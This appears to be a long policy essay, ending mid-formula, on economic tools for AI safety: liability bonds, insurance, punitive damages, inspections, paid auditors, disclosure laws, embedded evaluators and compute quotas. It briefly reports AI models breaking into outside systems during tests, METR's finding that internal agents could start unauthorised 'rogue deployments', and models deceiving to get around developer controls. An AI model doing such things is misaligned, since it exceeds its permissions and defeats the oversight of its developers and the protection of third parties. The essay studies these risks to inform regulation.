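When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't pollute groundwater. Some small producers in Texas went out of business without plugging their wells, which became known as "orphan" wells. A 2001 law required producers to cover such costs with insurance or a bond, which is a third party's guarantee of payment. Premiums depended on a producer's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

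Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects. The requirement applied to each producer when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose a later one. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers that already needed a bond with that of similar producers that did not need one yet. These are the main results in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*:

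| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Yearly share of producers leaving the industry | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease, among producers that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

The rule worked partly by driving out careless producers. About 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the first year, up from 17% the year before, while the exit rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Producers with the worst environmental records were among those that left, and larger ones with better records took over most of the production.

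The results for departures and output are the most reliable, because Boomhower could tie them closely to the dates when the rule took effect. The results for violations and blowouts compare the years before and after the law passed in June 2001, so something else could have contributed. But when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, blowouts in Texas still fell by 51%. The other changes to Texas's oil rules in those two years were mostly procedural.

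Producers can still avoid some of the cost. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to pass to low-value companies, and transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. An AI company could similarly move its most dangerous experiments to a small subsidiary or contractor. Bonds can also be too small. In 2019, GAO, the US government's auditor, found that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells on federal land would probably not cover the clean-up.

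### What insurers will cover

Insurers in Texas could learn from thousands of producers and years of accidents. Insurers covering AI have much less experience, and many of their customers could suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million, each with a 1% chance of a claim per year. If the claims are independent, it expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same AI model and one flaw affects them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. *The coverage gap* cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company but not thousands of claims from a single failure.

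Many insurers are therefore preparing to exclude AI. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard American policy forms introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to other kinds of policy.

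Insurers have not completely withdrawn from covering AI risk. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that ordinary policies still cover many AI losses, and AIG told a state regulator that it had no plans to use the AI exclusions it had sought approval for. Exclusions could even encourage care, since an uninsured company has to pay for its own mistakes, but only up to the amount of money it has.

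Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re's policy covers losses from a model's own errors but not from malicious attacks (IT-Online, *iTOO partners with Munich Re on AI performance insurance*, 2026). Chaucer and Armilla (2026) offer AI liability cover of $25 million or more per organisation. In September, CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026). From January 2027, Cowbell will cover small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

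These policies would cover only a small fraction of what a frontier company could owe. Munich Re's limit is $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers specialising in AI told the paper that the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers have an interest in high estimates because they sell policies, but Anthropic also warned investors that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports.

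Small policies give a frontier company little financial reason to be careful. If an insurer charged the expected loss on $50 million of cover, a company with a 5% annual risk of a full payout would pay $2.5 million a year, and one with a 1% risk would pay $500,000. The $2 million saved is less than 1% of the $230 million that the careful company spends on safety in the example. The insurer's tests may matter more than the premium. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely errors are before they sell a policy, so buying one often means letting an outsider examine the system.

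### Proposals for uninsurable disasters

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of uninsurable disasters when they cause smaller accidents. Suppose a weakness in a company's systems has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which nobody could pay for. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. The same weakness also has a 5% yearly chance of causing a $10 million accident. If courts added $20 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident, the company would expect to pay an extra $1 billion a year, giving it a reason to fix the weakness before a disaster happened.

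American law doesn't currently let courts use punitive damages to make firms pay for harm they risked but didn't cause. Punitive damages require reckless or malicious behaviour, and there is no precedent for using them this way. Weil thinks legislation is the likelier route. Courts would also need a credible estimate of the chance of disaster. If the correct damages were $20 billion, an estimate ten times too high would add $180 billion to the bill.

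Weil concedes that the proposal works poorly if disasters come without smaller accidents first. If the chance of the smaller accident were 0.5% instead of 5%, the punitive damages would have to be $200 billion, which many companies couldn't pay. A company might also find a cheap way to prevent the smaller accidents without making the disaster less likely. Halving their frequency would save it $500 million a year in expected punitive damages, but the public would be in almost as much danger. Weil would therefore set high damages only where preventing the smaller harm would also help prevent the larger one. That test is right in principle, but to apply it, a court would have to understand the causes of a disaster that has never happened.

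Friedman would instead make frontier companies share the cost. If one caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest in proportion to how risky each was. This would give companies more reason to watch each other. In the earlier example of five companies, a precaution at one saved each rival $20 million because an accident would have cost each of them $2 billion. If shared liability raised that cost to $10 billion, the precaution would save each rival $100 million, and each could afford to spend much more pressing for it.

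A company could take more risks if its rivals pay for part of the damage, so Friedman would make the company at fault exhaust its own money first. Its incentive to avoid harm would then be no weaker than it is now, since victims already bear whatever a bankrupt company can't pay. Measuring risk is a harder problem. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and revenue, but these mostly measure how big a company is, so a large careful company could owe more than a small careless one. The pool would also be limited. Weil estimates that a similar way of spreading liability would increase the largest harm companies could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

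Compulsory insurance would give insurers some say in the decision. Weil proposes requiring companies to insure both the training and the release of their models, with more cover for models that could be more dangerous. A company whose managers underestimated the risk would still have to persuade an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford. But the Texas rule worked in a market where cover was available. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Requiring that much would currently amount to a ban on frontier training, while requiring $50 million would change very little. Shavell adds that if insurers can't observe how careful companies are, forcing companies to buy full cover can make them less careful.

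Some people in the industry want a government backstop, which could make higher requirements possible. The best-known model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power. Reactor owners now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, they all contribute to a shared fund that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the nuclear industry's liability at that level, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage.

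A cap on liability weakens incentives in the same way as a company's inability to pay full damages. If an AI company owed at most $16 billion for a $100 billion disaster, it would spend about $280 million a year on safety instead of $460 million, and the risk would be 0.6% instead of 0.1%. The government could charge companies for the risk above the cap, but it would need to know how careful each one was to set a fair price, just as a private insurer would. Nuclear owners also answer to a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that combining liability with regulation is generally better than either alone, because regulators don't know enough about the risks and companies can escape lawsuits or run out of money.

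## Do inspections, audits and disclosure rules make firms safer?

A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, but first it has to find out how careful each company is. It can send inspectors, rely on outside auditors, or make companies publish information and leave the response to customers, staff and journalists. Economists have measured how well each approach works in other industries, with widely varying results. Much seems to depend on who chooses the inspector and who pays.

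### Inspections and press releases

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so the workplaces they visit may have more injuries than others even if the visits help. California avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces at random. According to the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 companies picked this way with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable effect on jobs, sales or company survival.

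The department rates this evidence as moderate. The three economists did not have the list from which the state drew the names, so they built a comparison group by matching companies by industry and region. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

The same team later studied a real lottery, covering 13,251 especially hazardous American workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that selection for an inspection reduced serious injuries by only 3% over four years, just short of statistical significance. But inspectors never reached about 20% of the selected workplaces, and they visited 24% of the others within the next three years. A rough correction for both is

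3% / (0.80 − 0.24) ≈ 5.4%

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented. Arnold Ventures' more cautious estimate of 0.8 injuries per inspection raises that to $4,250, which is still cheap. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. A regulator would need a long record of injuries to target inspections that well, and AI has no such record of disasters.

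Publicity can extend an inspection's effect to workplaces that inspectors never visit. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade journals whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so the two groups should have differed little except in publicity.

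After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Serious accidents there also fell. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Johnson estimated in this draft that one press release deterred as many violations as at least 40 inspections. In the version published in 2020, the estimate was 210 inspections, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The 73% figure stayed the same, but the comparison with inspections evidently depends on the method of calculation.

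Companies had good reason to fear the publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavourings supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about press releases than fines. But Johnson found no improvement where unions were weak, perhaps because workers there who read the same news could do little about it.

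### When the factory pays its auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. No auditor could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the state could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But a plant could often buy a report for less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

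Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They also assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, nearly twice the usual price. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

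Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform changed auditors' behaviour rather than only attracting more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants.

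Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think each change depended on the others. An auditor who took proper measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more, but the average fee rose by only 21,000, so the higher fee alone would not have made honesty profitable. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors work. Without the repeat visits, auditors could have kept the higher fee and made up the numbers as before.

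### The restaurant grades

The best-known success for disclosure came from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world then adopted restaurant grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found another explanation. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. Admissions peaked around 1994 and were already falling when grading began. The original method also produced almost the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties, where restaurants had no new grades. Once they accounted for the outbreak, they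 found no evidence that grading had reduced illness.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They agreed that hospital admissions in Los Angeles had not fallen significantly more than in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the whole region. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) find this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and the supposed effect appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of the county's 20,000 restaurants. Much of the outbreak seems to have come from a single egg ranch, which later began pasteurising its eggs.

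The reanalysis is more convincing, but it covers only illness. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other findings, that inspection scores rose and that customers paid more attention to hygiene. Restaurants may well have cleaned up for the inspectors without preventing much illness.

| Scheme | Who chose and paid the inspector | What the inspector checked | What followed a bad result |
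|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA inspections | The government | The workplace | Fines and, above a cutoff, local publicity |
| Gujarat's old audits | The factory | Often very little | Not much, because the regulator distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Researchers chose at random, and a common fund paid | Pollution, with repeat checks on 20% of readings | Fines, closure or disconnection |
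| Los Angeles grades | The county | Kitchen hygiene | A poor grade on display |

In the successful schemes, someone independent of the company checked the hazard itself, and a bad result cost the company money. Independent inspectors also assigned the Los Angeles grades, but a kitchen's hygiene score may have had little to do with whether its eggs were contaminated. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by checking a company's documents when the danger lies in its training systems.

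### What the law requires of AI companies

Four sets of rules now matter most for frontier companies in the United States and Europe. One of them, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Main duties of the largest developers | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
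| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report an incident | State attorney general, alongside a new oversight office | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce their serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
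| US pre-release testing framework, from a June 2026 executive order | Give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (officially voluntary) | Federal government | None in the order |

California's fines are tiny compared with the cost of safety work. In the earlier spending example, the company that considered only its own losses spent $230 million a year on safety. If it broke its published framework by cutting all of that spending, it would still save money after paying the maximum fine for 200 violations. The European Commission could fine a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion. At that level, about a 15% chance of being caught and fined the full amount would be enough to cancel out the expected saving (230/1,500).

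OSHA's press releases deterred violations, and publicity might likewise deter AI companies more than California's fines. Skilled AI researchers can easily find work at a rival, so they have the bargaining power that seemed to matter in Johnson's study. But California receives the incident reports in confidence, and the yearly summary it must publish from 2027 will be anonymized, whereas OSHA's press releases named the violator.

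The California law also defines critical incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts when it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and began in a test, so lawyers could dispute whether a similar event would be reportable.

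The European rules come closest to the Gujarat reform, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A company that refuses access risks a fine, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The AI Office has had its full enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to judge the results.

The American framework is harder to assess because the government has published little about it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes it as licensing in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's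 request. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

Losing its best products for almost three weeks costs a company far more than a $1 million fine. But a penalty encourages care only if companies know what kind of care will avoid it. OSHA's safety standards were public, even though it kept its cutoff for press releases secret. A test in the last 30 days before release also comes too late to prevent break-ins like those of 2026, which happened during tests and training. Preventing such break-ins requires having someone inside the company much earlier.

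### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to what its employees have. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

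In early 2026, Anthropic let METR review an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR had already seen a good deal of confidential material. It also received a revised version of the report, and said it would update its review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinions. This makes it harder for a company to win approval for one document and publish another.

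A pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developers' permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become harder to shut down as the models improved.

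Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that the embedded team's six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. They would have to read risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while also designing their own tests. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and Krell would treat the six-person team's findings as those of a pilot. Another specialist in the same article called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

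The more important difference from bank supervision is legal. A bank can't choose its government supervisor or dismiss one over a critical report, and the supervisor can order changes. Anthropic chose METR, and no law prevents it from ending their voluntary arrangement. METR can publish its criticism, subject to redactions, but it can't stop a training run. It has much better access than the old auditors in Gujarat had, but like them, it is chosen by the company it evaluates.

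Critics have also questioned METR's independence. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate and colleague of Amodei. The article is a partisan attack, and a personal connection doesn't show that METR's conclusions are wrong. But people at frontier companies often know people at the few groups able to evaluate them, and these connections would matter less if a public body assigned the evaluators.

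### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review is the best evidence so far that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It had much less confidence in their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

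It matters a great deal which reason is correct. A simple way to see this is to write the risk as

chance the model is misaligned × chance the safeguards fail × chance it is capable of catastrophe

Multiplying invented values of 20%, 50% and 1% gives a risk of 0.1%. If the chance that a later model is capable enough rises from 1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%. A "low risk" verdict that depends on a model's limited ability therefore needs to be reassessed with every substantial improvement. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

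The review also shows the value of giving outside reviewers access to unpublished material. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Redactions can limit what everyone else learns from such access. A separate METR study, published in November, found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions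 made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

That is a reasonable concern, but the company shouldn't be the only judge of it. A regulator could read the full text and decide what the public may see.

### Paying auditors to find fault

A government that tries to make auditors tougher by rewarding them for each unsafe company they catch could destroy the market for good audits. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows how this can happen, using a game-theoretic model in which good auditing tools are expensive and an AI company learns how good its auditor is before deciding whether to be careful.

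Suppose a good audit costs $1 million more than a useless one. Companies behave safely if they expect a good audit, so an auditor who does one finds nothing, collects no reward and loses the extra $1 million. A useless audit would also find nothing, without the extra cost. All the auditors therefore choose useless audits, and the companies go back to being careless.

Bova et al. recommend paying auditors whatever they find, unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. Let g be the payment in millions of dollars and d the chance that the government discovers a missed fault. A good auditor earns g − 1, and a useless one expects g(1 − d), so good work pays if

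g × d > 1

If the payment is $4 million, the government has to find more than a quarter of the missed faults, so it needs some ability to test models itself. Similarly, Gujarat's second-year scheme rewarded accurate readings whether or not they showed a violation.

The model has 50 AI companies, and the benefit of good incentives is weaker with about ten companies. It may be weaker still at the frontier, where there are fewer companies. Bova et al. also warn that effective auditors can slow companies down unnecessarily if the technology turns out to be less dangerous than the government feared.

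### Weak rules that lower safety

A minimum standard can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a provider that builds a general AI model and a business that adapts it for customers. The provider acts first, and the two share the revenue.

A simplified version of the model with the same kind of cost curve shows the problem. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds x units pays x²/100. Each company adds 25 units, because any more would cost it more than the 0.5 it gets back per unit. The product has 50 units of safety, and each company earns 18.75 after costs.

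Now the government requires the business's product to have at least 40 units of safety. The provider can stop its own safety work, knowing that the business has to make up the difference. The business adds 40 units at a cost of 16 and earns only 4, while the provider's profit rises to 20. Everyone has obeyed the law, but safety has fallen from 50 units to 40.

Rules for both companies can fix this. If the provider has to reach 50 units of safety and the finished product 100, each company adds 50 and earns 25. Safety doubles and both make more money than without any rules, because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues find that a rule covering only the provider does not backfire in this way. This is reassuring about SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which mainly regulate the companies that build the models.

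Tsoy, whose model of business customers appeared earlier, finds that a minimum safety rule doesn't backfire even when it covers only the businesses. A minimum below what the market already provides changes nothing, and a higher one never makes the provider do less safety work. He attributes the difference partly to how his model treats competition and bargaining over fees. In the simplified example, the two companies together earn 37.5 if the provider does its share of the safety work and 24 if it does none. If their contract gave the provider half of that profit, it would get 18.75 by doing its share and only 12 by leaving the work to the business.

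The danger is therefore greatest where a provider's share of revenue doesn't depend on its safety work. Tsoy's result is limited because he assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. In his model, very strict rules can also drive the provider out of the market.

### Paperwork in place of safety

Like ratings, disclosure rules can divert part of a fixed safety budget from work that reduces risk. In the earlier spending example, moving a tenth of the company's $230 million from safety work to paperwork would raise the yearly risk of disaster from 1% to about 1.26%. But some paperwork does reduce risk. Anthropic, for example, discovered its break-ins by searching old test records.

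A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding rules for models used inside the company. California requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them decide much of the content. A minimum standard for the content would reduce the incentive to promise less.

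Companies' disclosures can be accurate and still mislead. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, says companies often run their models internally without the safeguards they use for the public. He thinks the tests they publish may not represent how they actually use the models. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into other organisations' systems.

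David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned in autumn 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that the fix had to go deeper than particular rules or laws, to the companies' culture. He is only one of many employees, but he knew better than most how much care went into the cards. His view doesn't make disclosure rules useless, but without repeat visits like those in Gujarat, a regulator has little way to tell whether a company does the safety work or only writes about it.

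### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The agency is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices and has no special AI law to enforce.

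The obvious worry is that companies will stop looking for incidents, or stop writing them down. If Anthropic's reward for searching its records and publishing the results is a legal investigation, a rival's lawyers may advise against doing the same. A company thinking only of money will disclose an incident if

cost of disclosing < chance of exposure × cost if exposed after hiding it

Suppose a company would face $5 million in legal costs if it disclosed an incident. If it hid the incident, there would be a 10% chance of the incident coming out and costing it $20 million. Hiding the incident costs $2 million on average, so the company keeps quiet. An inquiry that raised the cost of disclosure would give it more reason to do so.

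But subpoenas also make hidden incidents more likely to come out. If they raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%, hiding would cost $6 million on average and the company would do better to disclose. The FTC therefore discourages disclosure if it investigates only companies that have reported incidents, but it removes much of the advantage of staying silent if it also demands records from companies that have reported none.

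There is a good case for the FTC's inquiry. Google and OpenAI were both slow to disclose some of their models' intrusions. An agency that can compel evidence can check a company's claims about such events, which customers cannot do. The FTC's ordinary job includes investigating companies that advertise safeguards they know are failing. Anthropic has warned, according to Axios, that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, but those changes might be improvements.

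The American aviation regulator enforces its rules without discouraging pilots from reporting mistakes. Pilots who report an unintentional mistake within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. The FTC could similarly be more lenient with companies that report a failure promptly and fix it, while punishing concealment and false advertising.

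The FTC often ends an investigation with a settlement that requires regular outside assessments, sometimes for 20 years. Under a 2012 order, Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to assess its privacy controls. The firm reported in 2017 that the controls were working, although Facebook had learned during the period under review that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. If the AI inquiry ends in a similar settlement, the FTC should choose the assessors itself, pay them from a fund outside the companies' control, and have someone else repeat a sample of their tests.

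## Should safety spending be fixed by law or by agreement between companies?

A rule could require every frontier company to spend at least a certain amount on safety, so that none falls behind its rivals by spending on it. This would be simpler than having inspectors and auditors judge how careful each company is. Governments could impose the minimum, or the companies could agree on one themselves. A law or an agreement could also limit how quickly companies release new models, which would give safety work more time.

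### Minimum shares

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In July 2026 Anthropic used 6% of its research computing for safety, far below a third, although a budget also includes salaries and other costs.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that each company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability work. Companies could keep earning money while their models improved more slowly. The proposal would also ban companies from buying AI-generated data. Otherwise, a company could sell computing power to a "customer" that used it to produce training data, then buy the data back.

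The effect of a required share depends on how safety work is defined. Suppose 6% of a company's research computing goes to work that is clearly about safety, 64% to work that is clearly about capability, and 30% to work that serves both, such as training a model to follow instructions. Anthropic's rule for ties does not count the mixed work as safety, so the company's safety share is 6%. If the mixed work counted as safety, the share would be 36%, and the company would meet a one-third requirement without changing its work.

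The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could distinguish safety work from capability work, because a company knows much more about its own research than the regulator does. It would instead require companies to publish the code and results of whatever they do with the safety share. A company that used the share for capability work would then pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors.

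Requiring companies to publish their safety research could also make it less relevant to the systems that matter most, because companies may keep their best models and methods out of experiments they have to publish. The Project would let companies withhold details such as a model's design. It would start with a share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capability.

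Companies don't yet keep the accounts that a rule on safety spending would need. Gan points out that Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool and based its 6% figure on best-effort labels.

### Paying with public money

A subsidy could raise safety spending without a fixed minimum. In the earlier spending example, a company that bore a tenth of the loss from a disaster spent $230 million a year. If the government paid 90% of its safety costs, the company would spend $460 million, the best level for society. That would cost taxpayers about $414 million a year, and half of that would go toward spending the company would have done anyway. Subsidising only the spending above $230 million would halve the bill, but the company would then have a reason to understate what it would have spent on its own.

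A subsidy also rewards companies for relabelling capability work as safety work, since each dollar that passes earns them 90 cents. Jensen and colleagues' warning that subsidies can intensify a race also applies here.

Governments can avoid much of this by paying for research outside the companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. It also recommends public research programmes on ways to verify how companies use their computing power. The money could come from the industry. Gan notes that Jones, who estimated how much society should spend on AI risk, ends his paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Outside researchers would still need access to frontier models, which only the companies can give them.

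### Limits on risk

A company can satisfy a spending rule with a wasteful safety programme as well as with a good one. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers, in principle, to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month.

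A risk limit rewards any measure that reduces danger. A company could meet it by choosing a safer but less efficient training method, or by withdrawing a model it had found to misbehave. A company with a strong safety case could move faster. Requiring a fixed share of computing for safety offers none of these incentives. According to the Project, it also gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when that time is least useful. In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a company under a risk limit slows down only as much as it has to and moves the freed computing into safety research.

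The 1% figure is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The Project acknowledges this and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 42% (1 − 0.99^54). The Project chose 1% as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

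Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to enforce such a limit. METR's reviews, the closest thing to these assessments, don't quantify it. The Project also worries that companies would press assessors for lenient estimates, and that a hostile government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. Requiring a fixed share of computing is cruder, but the rule applies equally to every company and an auditor can check compliance. A modest share is therefore more practical than a risk limit for now, provided companies must publish the work.

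### Who should give up the computing?

Extra computing for safety has to come from capability research or from serving customers. Gan compares the two options in a model of one company over 18 months, the same period as in Gan's race model. The period ends when AI outperforms top human experts. At the start, the company uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

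Capability advances in proportion to the square root of research computing, so halving the research share slows progress by about 29%. Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½ × √(safety share/5%)]

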